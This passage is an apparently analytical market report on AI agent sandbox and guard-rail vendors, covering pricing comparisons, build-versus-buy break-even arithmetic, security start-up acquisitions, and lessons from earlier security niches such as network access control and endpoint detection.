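But Nitro Sandboxes supplies only the boundary around the agent. Cross warns that the customer still has to restrict outgoing network traffic. Somebody must also prepare the snapshots, handle the passwords and reset the machines between tasks. Independent sandbox companies mostly sell this work. A company that advertises little more than a strong microVM now competes with something customers can get free by adding a line of configuration.

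### Free software

Open-source software can also do much of the remaining work. Agent Sandbox, from the Kubernetes project, creates an isolated workspace for each agent on machines the company already runs. According to *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026), it can use gVisor or Kata for isolation and keep a pool of sandboxes ready to shorten the wait. AWS Labs publishes a guide to running it on Amazon's Kubernetes service. The paper's examples, from October 2026, still use an interface labelled "alpha", so a cautious company might wait before relying on Agent Sandbox.

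Nvidia gives away OpenShell, which runs agents in sandboxes and enforces rules on their files and network access. Docker Sandboxes is also free and gives each session its own microVM. There are free guard rails too, such as Cisco's Project Quarry, a rule language for detecting attacks in which each step looks harmless on its own (Townsend, 2026, *Cisco Open Sources Quarry to Catch AI Agent Attacks*).

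Nvidia earns its money from chips and Cisco from network equipment and security products, so both gain if more companies feel safe using agents. They can therefore afford to give away sandboxes and guard rails, which a start-up with nothing else to sell can't do.

The Agent Security Index (2026), a directory of guard rails and related tools, listed 102 products on 20 November. Of these, 42 were open source and 28 belonged to larger companies. The two groups may overlap, so between 32 and 60 were closed-source products from independent sellers.

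Someone still has to install free software, patch it and fix it when it fails at night. Many companies would rather pay a vendor to do this, so open source does more to limit vendors' prices than to remove the need for vendors.

### The argument that sandboxes are becoming interchangeable

In the essay *Sandboxes*, crystalxtang predicts that only a handful of independent providers will remain. Starting a sandbox is no longer hard, because the isolation technology is widely available and providers' start-up times are converging. The most dangerous competitors are therefore the cloud companies, which already own the machines and the services around them. Agent toolkits also let developers swap one provider for another, so switching should take almost no effort.

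Small teams would then use whatever their hosting company includes, and the largest users would build their own. The essay's example is an AI search company that started on E2B when it only needed somewhere to run untrusted code. Its main product later needed to support long sessions, save files and coordinate many steps. The company eventually replaced E2B with its own platform, designed around its traffic.

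This example involves one unnamed company, and crystalxtang doesn't say what the new platform cost. The essay describes E2B as betting on short jobs that save nothing when they end, so the search company may have outgrown that product. A different vendor might have kept it as a customer.

The prediction about switching costs also fits short jobs better than long ones. If a sandbox runs one script and disappears, a developer can change providers by editing a few lines of code. If an agent has worked in the same sandbox for a month, its files, installed programs, saved snapshots and network rules all have to move with it. Yet crystalxtang expects long-running agents to become the most important part of the market. If they do, switching could become harder, which would help whichever provider the customer chose first.

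The essay does allow that some independent startups could survive. Most teams can't afford to build a platform, and large companies want more control than current products give them. Both groups may need a specialist vendor for years.

In autumn 2025, the research firm Gartner made a similar forecast about agent products in general. It found that supply far exceeded demand and that a technical lead now lasted only months, according to TechTarget's *Glut of AI agent tools faces paradox of choice, skills gap*. Gartner expected large, rich vendors to win, and one of its analysts thought start-ups would begin to drop out before the end of that year. Daytona and Modal have since grown extremely fast. They may be exceptions, but an investor who applied the forecast to every agent start-up would have missed both.

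### Daytona's reply

Burazin heard this objection from investors. He told Kahn that the big cloud companies built nearly everything on a few core services, which they designed to keep their machines as fully used as possible. To match Daytona, he said, they would have to create what amounts to a new company inside the old one. He conceded that they could, but said it would not be easy.

Burazin's main evidence is Daytona's speed. Daytona can set up a sandbox in 60 milliseconds, while an ordinary virtual machine from a big cloud provider takes 30 seconds to many minutes. Daytona copies snapshots of prepared machines onto its servers' drives in advance. When an agent needs one, Daytona attaches a processor and memory and resumes the snapshot.

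However, four months before Kahn's article appeared, AWS had launched a product that also starts from snapshots. AWS's *Run isolated sandboxes with full lifecycle control* promises "near-instant launch and resume" for Lambda MicroVMs. That is advertising, not a measurement, but the product runs on Firecracker, which boots in about an eighth of a second. Daytona may still be faster, but probably by only a fraction of a second, which won't much help an agent that waits a minute for its model.

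AWS also did this without rebuilding its core services, since Firecracker already ran its older Lambda product. At the company's December conference, its chief executive, Matt Garman, called the agent "an important new customer". *Agents at the center* (Albertson, 2026) reports that Garman also said the hardware underneath agents is not new, though their architecture may be. Burazin's argument depends on the opposite view, that agents need a new kind of cloud.

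At launch, the AWS product ran only on ARM processors and in five regions, and it blocked a type of network traffic that containers inside it needed to look up addresses (theburningmonk, 2026, *What you need to know about Lambda MicroVMs*). AWS can probably fix these problems fairly quickly. Daytona's speed in starting tens of thousands of sandboxes at once may be harder to copy, and it matters more to Daytona's training customers.

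AWS's product range partly supports Burazin's argument. A customer running an agent's code on AWS can choose among Lambda MicroVMs, Nitro Sandboxes, the Kubernetes Agent Sandbox and a managed service called AgentCore Runtime. Some developers will prefer a company that sells one product and has already made these choices.

### Comparing prices

The table compares list prices published by Daytona, AWS, Dedalus Labs, Vercel and E2B (*How do I calculate the price of a sandbox?*). Northflank's prices come from its own comparison with AWS (Adeboye, 2026, *AWS Lambda MicroVMs pricing vs Northflank*), and Modal's come from the online *Sandbox Pricing Calculator*. The Vercel and Modal figures date from spring 2026. The fourth column gives the hourly price of a machine with two vCPUs (virtual processors) and 4 gigabytes of memory that is busy for the whole hour.

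| Provider | One vCPU for an hour | One GB of memory for an hour | Busy machine for an hour | Processor time charged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northflank | $0.0167 | $0.0083 | $0.067 | All running time |
| Dedalus Labs | $0.0454 | $0.0146 | $0.149 | All running time |
| Daytona | $0.0504 | $0.0162 | $0.166 | All running time |
| E2B | $0.0504 | $0.0162 | $0.166 | All running time |
| Modal | $0.071 | $0.024 | $0.238 | Only active use |
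| AWS Lambda MicroVMs | $0.0997 | $0.0132 | $0.252 | A baseline, plus active use above it |
| Vercel | $0.128 | $0.0424 | $0.426 | Only active use |

Some of these companies already price their sandboxes like interchangeable goods. E2B and Daytona charge the same rates for processors and memory. Dedalus Labs advertises that it is "10% cheaper than Daytona", and its rates are exactly 10% lower.

The most expensive provider charges more than six times as much as the cheapest, which wouldn't last if customers chose only on price. Vercel can probably charge more because its customers already host their websites there. This fits crystalxtang's claim that small teams use what their platform offers, but it also means a platform's sandbox doesn't have to be cheap.

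The price order changes when the machine isn't busy. An agent spends much of its time waiting for the model. If its processor works for a quarter of each hour, Modal's price falls to about 13 cents, below Daytona's 16.6 cents, and Vercel's falls to about 23 cents.

AWS gives an example that favours its own way of charging. A hundred developers each use a sandbox for 50 hours a month. The sandboxes need four vCPUs and 8 GB for a quarter of that time, and one vCPU and 2 GB for the rest. AWS would charge $1,241 a month, including saving and restoring the machines. At Daytona's rates, 5,000 hours of the full-size machine would cost $1,656, before any idle time. But if the sandboxes needed their full size all the time, AWS would charge more than $2,500. A buyer therefore needs a record of how its own agents use their machines to compare list prices usefully.

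The rates also leave out minimum commitments. One E2B pricing page lists a minimum of $2,000 a month for large customers, and another lists $3,000. The higher minimum would pay for about 25 of the machines in the table running continuously, so it would hardly affect a company that needs thousands of them.

### When a customer should build its own

A company that builds its own platform pays for engineers and saves money on each hour of use:

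break-even hours a year = yearly cost of the platform ÷ saving per sandbox-hour

Suppose the platform costs $600,000 a year, enough for perhaps three engineers, and saves 5 cents per sandbox-hour. The company breaks even at 12 million sandbox-hours a year, or about 1,370 sandboxes running continuously. That much usage would cost almost $2 million a year at Daytona's list price for the machine in the table.

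The saving depends on how fully the company uses its own machines:

saving per hour = vendor's price − (cost of the company's own machine ÷ share of the time it is in use)

AWS lists a machine with four vCPUs and 16 GB of memory at 16.3 cents an hour, or 4.6 cents with a three-year commitment. A sandbox with two vCPUs fits in half of that machine, with memory to spare. The next table compares AWS's pricing with Daytona's 16.6 cents.

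| How the company rents its machines | Own cost per sandbox-hour | Saving per hour | Break-even if the platform costs $600,000 | Break-even if it costs $1.2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the hour, in use 90% of the time | $0.091 | $0.075 | 8 million hours | 16 million hours |
| For three years, in use 50% of the time | $0.046 | $0.120 | 5 million hours | 10 million hours |
| For three years, in use 15% of the time | $0.152 | $0.013 | 45 million hours | 90 million hours |

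The last row uses Daytona's own average of 15%. A laboratory whose training runs start and stop as suddenly would save very little by buying machines just for sandboxes. If it can use the machines for other work between training runs, building in-house becomes much more attractive.

The break-even point also depends on the vendor. Northflank charges 6.7 cents an hour, so a company that builds its own platform and keeps its machines half full saves only about 2 cents an hour and needs 29 million hours to break even at the lower platform cost. Cheap competitors therefore hurt Daytona, but they also give customers a reason not to build their own platform.

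By these numbers, most customers are far too small to justify building their own sandboxes. Daytona describes an account with 500 vCPUs and 1,000 GB of memory, which costs about $42 an hour at full use. A year of full use would cost $368,000 and supply 2.2 million sandbox-hours, below every break-even point in the table. Daytona's largest customer starts 850,000 sandboxes every day. If each ran for ten minutes, they would total 52 million hours a year, enough to justify building in every case but one.

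Vendors are therefore most likely to lose their highest-paying customers, but they can offer discounts to keep them. If Daytona cut its prices by 30%, a company that built its own platform for $600,000 and kept its machines half full would need 8.5 million hours to break even instead of 5 million. Daytona and E2B also let large customers run the vendor's software on their own cloud accounts. The vendor then earns less from renting out machines but keeps the customer.

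Comparing building and buying on cost alone leaves out the risk of getting security wrong, since an in-house team has to find and fix the security flaws in its own system. It also leaves out how well a product fits the company's needs, which seems to have mattered more than price to the search company that left E2B.

### What guard-rail acquisitions reveal

Large security companies have often bought guard-rail start-ups instead of building the products themselves. New Market Pitch's market overview, *AI Safety* (2026), lists the 2025 purchases of Protect AI, Lakera and CalypsoAI. In November 2026, CrowdStrike agreed to buy Fiddler AI and Dreadnode for a reported $495 million (Deutscher, 2026, *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M*). In December, F5, which sells networking and security products, agreed to buy Zenity for $700 million (Deutscher,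 2026, *F5 to acquire AI agent security specialist Zenity for $700M*).

Information on the two August 2026 purchases comes from two SecurityInfoWatch articles, *Fortinet Acquires Virtue AI to Expand AI Runtime Security* (2026) and *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026). Most of the prices from 2024 and 2025 are press estimates, so the ratios in the last column are rough. A dash marks a missing figure.

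| Company | Date | Buyer | Price | Capital raised | Price ÷ capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Intelligence | August 2024 | Cisco | About $400M (reported) | $44M | 9 |
| Protect AI | April 2025 | Palo Alto Networks | $650M to $700M (reported) | $108M | 6 |
| Prompt Security | August 2025 | SentinelOne | About $250M (reported) | $23M | 11 |
| CalypsoAI | September 2025 | F5 | $180M | $43M | 4 |
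| Lakera | September 2025 | Check Point | About $300M (reported) | $30M | 10 |
| Promptfoo | March 2026 | OpenAI | — | $23M | — |
| Enkrypt AI | August 2026 | Anaconda | — | — | — |
| Virtue AI | August 2026 | Fortinet | — | — | — |
| Fiddler AI and Dreadnode | November 2026 | CrowdStrike | $495M together (reported) | — | — |
| Zenity | December 2026 | F5 | $700M | — | — |

One of the buyers is an AI developer, OpenAI, which bought Promptfoo, a maker of tools for testing AI applications. *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (Kovacs, 2026) lists 37 significant security deals announced in October 2026, and Anthropic and Cohere were also among the companies that announced them.

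Start-ups are acquired for different reasons, but the press releases read much the same. The buyer may want the revenue from a start-up's many paying customers. It may lack a feature that its own customers keep asking for, and buying a team may be quicker than hiring one. Or the start-up may be unable to raise more money and decide to sell while it still has some value.

Comparing a company's sale price with the capital investors put in helps to identify a failed business. Venture investors usually hold preferred shares, which normally entitle them to their money back before founders and employees receive anything. If a company raised $50 million and sells for $40 million, its investors lose money and its founders may get nothing. Few founders would choose that if they could continue alone. If the same company sells for $500 million, the sale probably wasn't a rescue.

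None of the five sales with a ratio in the table looks like a rescue. Even CalypsoAI, which had the lowest ratio, sold for about four times the capital it had raised. But companies are more likely to publicise a high price than a low one, so the deals with undisclosed prices could well include worse results.

A high ratio of purchase price to revenue doesn't show whether a start-up has met real demand or just built a feature the buyer lacks. Suppose a security company has 20,000 customers and expects 5% of them to pay an extra $50,000 a year for a guard rail. That would bring in $50 million a year, so the company could sensibly pay $300 million for a start-up with hardly any revenue. The price would reflect the buyer's sales force more than anything the start-up achieved by itself. It would still be evidence that the buyer expects demand, but the buyer already has the customers.

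F5's two purchases fit this explanation fairly well. Fifteen months after it agreed to buy CalypsoAI, F5 agreed to pay nearly four times as much for Zenity, which specialises in agents. CalypsoAI's technology may not have covered everything F5's customers wanted for their agents. To judge the price, it would help to know how much capital Zenity had raised. If it had raised $60 million, its investors would have done extremely well, but if it had raised $350 million, they would only have doubled their money.

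The best evidence of whether a separate product will survive comes after a larger company buys the startup. Check Point bought Lakera, and the Agent Security Index now lists Lakera Guard as Check Point AI Guardrails, so the product still exists though Lakera is no longer independent. If Check Point can charge separately for it and customers renew, people want a separate product. If Check Point ends up including it free in a larger package, then Lakera's product was really a feature. New Market Pitch expects many of the early guard rails to become features of larger security platforms.

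Some independent companies are still raising large sums. New Market Pitch reports that Noma Security raised $100 million in July 2025 and WitnessAI raised $58 million in January 2026. Adding these two rounds, which the earlier count left out, raises the guard-rail total from $86 million to $244 million. WitnessAI also reported that its annual recurring revenue had grown by more than 500% in a year, but it is hard to judge how large that revenue is without the starting amount.

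But an independent startup can soon be bought. New Market Pitch named Enkrypt AI among the notable independent companies in June 2026, and within seven weeks Anaconda had bought it. A company choosing a guard rail now may soon find that its vendor has a new owner, so it can ask for a contract that fixes the price for a few years, lets it leave if the vendor is sold, and lets it take its rules and logs with it.

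## What became of earlier crowded security niches

Investors have crowded into new kinds of security products before, and enough time has passed to see how several of those niches turned out. The number of companies usually fell sharply, but that alone doesn't show that customers never wanted the product.

### Why companies leave a growing market

In 1982 the economists Michael Gort and Steven Klepper published a study that traced the number of producers of 46 new products. Typically, a few companies made the product at first, and then many others entered. For a while, about as many companies entered as left. Then more left than entered, and the number of producers fell steeply before settling at a lower level. This steep fall is called a shakeout. Total output usually kept growing during it.

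Klepper later explained the pattern through the cost of research, which a company can spread over all its sales:

research cost per customer = yearly cost of research ÷ number of customers

Suppose every guard-rail vendor must spend $5 million a year to keep up with new attacks. That is $10,000 per customer for a vendor with 500 customers, but $500 for one with 10,000. The larger vendor can charge less or do more research, so it grows faster. As prices fall, newcomers stop entering because they can no longer cover their costs, and the smallest vendors leave. Lower prices and better products also attract more customers. If 30 vendors serve 3,000 customers and six vendors later serve 30,000, demand has grown tenfold even though four fifths of the companies have gone.

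Not every industry goes through a shakeout. *Product Strategies and Survival in Schumpeterian Environments* (Giarratana and Fosfuri, 2007) cites lasers, semiconductors and biotechnology as industries where many companies kept entering and leaving. Security as a whole looked similar for a long time. *Securing Their Future?* (Arora and Nandkumar, 2007) found no shakeout in information security by 2004. New threats kept creating new niches, so one niche could have a shakeout while companies rushed into another.

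An investor can learn more from total sales than from the number of companies. If companies leave while sales rise, the niche is probably in a shakeout. Falling sales are harder to interpret, because customers may have lost interest or a larger supplier may have started including the function for free. In the second case, more people use the function even though recorded sales shrink.

### Network access control

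In the early 2000s, an employee's laptop could catch a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and infect a whole office when it reconnected. Network access control (NAC) checked each device as it joined the network and blocked any that were unknown or lacked current anti-virus software or Windows updates, according to The Register's *Cisco-baiting security co goes titsup* (2008). Cisco, a leading network equipment maker, promoted the idea heavily but was slow to add it to its products, and upgrading to compatible Cisco hardware was expensive. eWeek's *Startups Rush to Fill NAC Void* (2005) described the small companies that tried to fill the gap.

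More than 30 vendors were selling network access control (NAC) by 2008, according to Dark Reading's *The Start of NAC Market Consolidation*. One of them, Caymas Systems, had closed in mid-2007. Lockdown Networks, which had raised about $15 million, closed in March 2008 and blamed slow adoption.

Yet the market seems to have been growing fast. *NAC Attack Fizzling for Smaller Startups* (Naraine, 2008) reports Gartner's estimate that revenue rose 87% in 2007, to $225 million, and its forecast of nearly $450 million for 2008. The evidence isn't entirely consistent. The trade magazine Network Computing dated the same $225 million to 2006 and found that fewer companies were deploying the product. But even $225 million, split evenly among 30 companies, is only $7.5 million each, and Cisco was competing for it too. By comparison, customers were spending about $3 billion a year on firewalls, according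 to eWeek's *At RSA, Microsoft, Cisco and TCG Lay Out (Again) the Future*.

Large suppliers had the advantage. Gartner's John Pescatore told customers that access control would soon be built into network equipment and Windows. SC Media's *Crowded NAC space spells doom for Lockdown Networks* quoted a 2008 industry report which found that companies were finally ready to buy, but predicted that they would choose suppliers with a wide range of products. Almost none of the specialists made a profit.

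Companies had also begun to worry less about worms on their own laptops and more about letting visitors' computers onto the network safely. Lockdown had its own problems, since Gartner couldn't confirm that any large customer was using its product. Thomas Ptacek, a security consultant, thought the company had "a real product and a decent team" but that no investor saw money in the market, according to Dark Reading's *Lockdown Networks Shuts Down*.

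Investors lost nearly everything they put into some of these companies. Daly (2009), in *ConSentry*, calculated that the access-control vendors that closed in 2009 had raised at least $212 million, including $81 million for ConSentry Networks. Another vendor, Mirage Networks, was sold that year for probably about $10 million. Including Mirage, investors put in $252 million and got back about 4 cents on the dollar.

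The product survived. Portnox, a specialist in access control, raised $38 million in 2025, according to the newsletter The Trident Radar's *2025 Cyber Funding Roundup*. So demand was real, but it arrived more slowly than investors had expected, and much of it went to companies that already supplied the network.

### Two earlier isolation products

FireEye sold computers that were installed in a customer's network and opened incoming files and links inside virtual machines to see what they did. If a document tried to change system settings or contact a strange server, the computer raised an alarm. This method could catch new malicious files, while anti-virus software mostly looked for ones it already knew. *Symphony Technology Group to Acquire FireEye Products Business for $1.2 Billion* (2021), an announcement by the law firm Paul Hastings, credits FireEye with pioneering the market for advanced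 threat detection.

FireEye went public in 2013. A year later, according to CRN's *FireEye To Sell Products Business To Symphony Technology Group For $1.2B*, it paid $1 billion for Mandiant, which investigates break-ins. In June 2021 it agreed to sell its products and the FireEye name to a group led by the private equity firm Symphony for $1.2 billion in cash, and kept Mandiant. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Firm Advises FireEye on $1.2 Billion Sale of Products Business* (2021), the sale covered network, email, endpoint and cloud security products. The price therefore doesn't show what the file-testing appliances were worth by themselves.

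The niche most likely declined because sellers of firewalls and email security added file testing to their own products. Those products already handled the same files, so customers had less reason to buy another machine. Customers still tested suspicious files, but many no longer bought a separate product for this.

Bromium isolated web pages and attachments on the office worker's own computer. It opened each one in a tiny virtual machine and deleted the machine when the user closed the page or file. A malicious document could then damage little beyond its own temporary machine. Bromium raised $116 million from investors including Andreessen Horowitz and Lightspeed, both of which now back agent companies. HP bought Bromium in 2019.

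These details come from *Sandbox Graveyard*, an unsigned online catalogue of security start-ups, so they are less certain than the FireEye figures. The catalogue has some errors, such as counting ThreatStream as acquired while describing it as still active. It only guesses that Bromium sold for a modest price and gives no figure, so its investors' return is unknown.

The catalogue attributes Bromium's fate to a product that was too specialised. It describes the 2022 sale of Hysolate, which isolated whole workspaces on a user's computer, as distressed. It lists Menlo Security, which isolates web pages in the cloud, as still independent. This fits the idea that isolation sells better when it runs away from the user's machine, but three companies are far too few to establish it.

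### Cloud access security brokers

In the early 2010s, employees increasingly kept company files in online services, often without telling the IT department. A cloud access security broker sits between employees and those services, or connects to the services directly. It shows the company which services its staff use and can block or encrypt confidential uploads.

Larger security companies bought many of the cloud access security brokers. *Sandbox Graveyard* lists two that Blue Coat Systems bought in 2015, Perspecsys and Elastica. Elastica had raised $36.3 million and sold for $280 million, nearly eight times as much. Bitglass had raised $150 million before Forcepoint bought it in 2021 for an undisclosed price.

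Netskope stayed independent and listed its shares in 2025, raising $908 million. By then, The Trident Radar classed it as a seller of combined network and security services, a much wider category than the niche it started in. Its rivals' products had become parts of larger packages. Elastica's investors did well even though the company did not survive, so an investor and a customer could reasonably disagree about whether this niche was a success.

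### Endpoint detection and response

Anti-virus software tries to stop malicious programs before they run, and some always get through. Endpoint detection and response software records what programs do on each computer and sends the data to a central service that looks for signs of an attack. Security staff can then cut an infected computer off from the network.

Endpoint security became a lasting category with several large independent companies. CrowdStrike went public in 2019 and agreed in November 2026 to buy two AI security companies. *Sandbox Graveyard* reports that SentinelOne, which had raised $697 million, went public in 2021 at a valuation of $8.9 billion. But BlackBerry lost 89% of what it paid for Cylance, which it bought for $1.4 billion in 2019 and sold for $160 million in 2024. Cylance's original investors, who had put in $297 million, did well from the sale to BlackBerry.

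Lam (2025), an analyst at 451 Research, suggests that these companies could grow because most customers already paid for anti-virus software. A newcomer could offer to replace it when the contract ran out, without persuading anyone to create a new budget. Lam also argues that data collected from customers makes such products harder to leave. An attack on one customer can help the vendor recognise the same attack elsewhere, which favours large vendors much as research costs do in Klepper's account.

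CrowdStrike and SentinelOne survived even though Microsoft controls Windows and sells a rival product. So a powerful supplier can enter a niche without ending the market for other companies' products.

| Niche | Did the problem last? | Did a separate product last? | Did independent companies last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network access control | Yes, though the main worry changed | Partly | A few specialists |
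| File-testing appliances | Yes | Mostly became a feature | FireEye's products went to a private equity group |
| Micro-virtualisation on office computers | Yes | Only on a small scale | HP bought Bromium |
| Cloud access security brokers | Yes | Mostly became part of wider packages | Netskope, with a broader product |
| Endpoint detection and response | Yes | Yes | CrowdStrike and SentinelOne, among others |

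The security problem lasted in all five niches, so its persistence doesn't explain why some did better than others. The supplier's position and the customer's existing budget seem to have mattered more.

### How agent sandboxes differ from FireEye and Bromium

Bromium's technology is similar to what today's sandbox companies sell, but delays matter more when a person is waiting than when an agent is. If isolation adds two seconds to each of the 60 pages and documents an office worker opens in a day, the worker loses about seven hours in a working year, and a company with 10,000 employees loses about 73,000. For an agent, the same 60 delays cost about half a cent in extra sandbox time at Daytona's list price. The agent's owner may not notice them, since the agent spends much longer waiting for its model.

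FireEye's appliances could either hold a message until they had tested the attachment, which delayed the recipient, or deliver the message and test a copy, which left the first recipient exposed. Attackers also learned to write files that behaved harmlessly inside a test machine. A sandbox for agents contains code while it runs, so the code doesn't have to be proven safe in advance. Guard rails are closer to FireEye's product, because they must either check an action before it happens or only report it afterwards, and attackers can adapt to them.

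Agents in the cloud also need their sandboxes in order to run, whereas office workers could still open their documents if their company cancelled Bromium. A company that runs agents for thousands of customers will therefore probably keep paying for sandboxes even in a year when it cuts its security budget. But this demand is for computers, and any adequate machine could meet it.

Sandboxes on developers' laptops have neither advantage. The agent works without one, and the developer has to deal with the set-up and connection problems that users described to Prasakis. A start-up selling them is in much the same position as Bromium was, and it also competes with many free products.

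Sandbox companies are more vulnerable to competition from large suppliers than one might expect from the other two comparisons. Firewall sellers already handled the traffic that FireEye wanted to inspect, and HP already sold the kind of computer that Bromium wanted to protect. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell sandboxes and own the data centres where many agents run. Sandbox start-ups will have to compete on ease of use, price or the ability to start thousands of machines at once.

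Guard rails may have a better chance than sandboxes of succeeding as endpoint detection did. A guard-rail vendor can cover agents from several makers, as CrowdStrike covers computers from several makers, and it can use what it learns from an attack on one customer to protect the others. A sandbox vendor gets less of this benefit, because a strong boundary doesn't need to recognise each new attack. But few companies have an old agent-security contract for a guard rail to replace, so vendors may have to persuade customers to approve new spending.

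### Survival rates of security start-ups

These five cases can't be used to estimate a success rate because they were selected for resembling agent security or being well known. People tend to remember niches that produced a very large company or a very large loss and forget small ones that faded because the problem went away, which may be why the problem lasted in all five cases. Even if the five were a random sample, finding lasting independent companies in three of them would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

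Larger studies avoid part of this bias by starting from lists of companies that entered the industry. *Cash-out or flame-out! Opportunity cost and entrepreneurial strategy* (Arora and Nandkumar, 2009) followed 286 security start-ups that entered between 1989 and 2004. By 2004, 23% had failed, including those sold in distress. Another 20% had "cashed out" by listing their shares or selling on good terms, and the other 57% were still operating. The study's count of acquisitions implies a slightly higher cash-out rate, about 24%. More of the companies must have failed later, since 45% had started after 2000 and the study could follow them for only a few years.

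Venture money made companies more likely both to cash out and to fail. Compared with carrying on, it multiplied the odds of cashing out in any given year by about 2.3 and the odds of failing by about 1.3. Of the companies whose founders had above-average work experience, 28% cashed out and 30% failed, while both rates were 19% for the others. Arora and Nandkumar argue that founders with good alternatives try for a quick, large success and give up sooner if it doesn't come. A customer that prefers a vendor with famous investors and experienced founders may therefore be choosing one less likely to stay independent.

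The 2007 study compared start-ups with established technology companies that moved into security, 343 entrants in all. Of the start-ups, 26% left the industry, compared with 14% of the established companies. After adjusting for differences in size, patents and trademarks, Arora and Nandkumar found that established companies were only about a fifth to a quarter as likely as start-ups to leave in a given year. Still, start-ups made up 83% of the entrants, so most of the companies that left had begun as start-ups, as had 11 of the 15 market leaders they list for 2007.

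The study also found that where more specialist firms licensed out the underlying technology, more companies entered without technology of their own, and companies were more likely to leave the market. Size and marketing also mattered more. Anyone can build a sandbox on Firecracker or gVisor without paying for a licence, so these effects should be at least as strong for sandboxes. A start-up with a good sandbox but few customers would have little to protect it from a larger rival.

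Giarratana and Fosfuri found much higher turnover. They identified 270 companies that introduced a security software product in the United States between 1989 and 1998, and recorded 162 exits, which is 60% of the companies, or about 27% of those active in an average year. They counted every departure from the American security software market as an exit, including the 22% in which the company continued elsewhere. This probably explains part of the gap between their figure and the 23% failure rate, so neither is the definitive rate for security start-ups.

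Companies kept entering despite the exits. Fosfuri, Giarratana and Sebrek, in *Resource partitioning and strategies in markets for technology*, counted 736 entrants between 1989 and 2002, nearly three times the earlier total.

Survivors tended either to keep releasing new versions of their first product or to spread into several kinds of security product. Among companies with products in only one category, each additional version was associated with an exit rate about a third lower. Companies that pursued both strategies hard gained less from each. Causation may partly run the other way, because a company has to survive to release more versions, but the result held when the study used only the previous year's releases. The earliest entrants had no clear advantage, so starting first is a weak reason to expect E2B or Modal to last.

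More recent figures come from Lam, who examined 110 finalists from 2014 to 2024 in a contest for security start-ups at the RSA Conference, a large industry event. By March 2025, 46 had been acquired and one had listed its shares. Only 11 of the 46 sold for more than investors had put in, so a sale was often a poor result even for companies that expert judges had picked. Some of the other 35 may have done better than they appear, because buyers often keep prices secret. The Trident Radar found a disclosed price for only 60 of the 599 security acquisitions it recorded in 2025.

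RSAC, the contest's organiser, describes the results differently, reporting that finalists since the contest began have raised more than $50.1 billion and that more than 100 have been acquired. Both descriptions can be accurate, but a count of acquisitions doesn't distinguish rescues from successful sales. In all five guard-rail sales where the price and funding are known, the company sold for more than it had raised, compared with 11 out of 46. This suggests either that AI security has done unusually well so far or that companies announced mainly the good prices.

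Selling security products is also expensive. Lam reports a forecast that listed security companies would spend an average of $2.43 on sales and marketing in 2025 for each new dollar of annual recurring revenue. At that rate, Mint Security's $35 million would buy about $14 million of annual recurring revenue, even if the company spent it all on sales and marketing. Sandbox companies may spend less on sales, since Daytona grew with hardly any sales staff, but this is probably not possible for guard-rail companies that must persuade a large customer's security, legal and engineering departments.

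The Trident Radar counted 190 security companies that shut down in 2025, up from 124 the year before. Of the 190, 89 had venture backing. The newsletter doesn't say how many companies were operating, so a failure rate can't be calculated from these counts.

Raising several rounds is some evidence of progress. Walker (2025) reports in *4369 Startups Founded in 2018 Where Are They Now* that only 14.8% of 4,369 American start-ups of all kinds founded in 2018 had reached a Series B after six years. Daytona reached its Series B about three years after its founding. But ConSentry closed after raising $81 million, not much less than Daytona's $91 million.

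It is too early to know how most current companies will do. In *Are cybersecurity firms different?*, Maréchal, Mermoud and colleagues (2025) used funding records from 2010 to 2022 to measure how long companies took to go from their first recorded funding round to a listing or sale. Security companies took 1,747 days on average, nearly five years, compared with 1,353 days for other information technology companies. These averages include only companies that had already listed or been sold, so the typical wait could be longer. An agent-security company that raised its first money in late 2025 would reach five years around the end of 2030.
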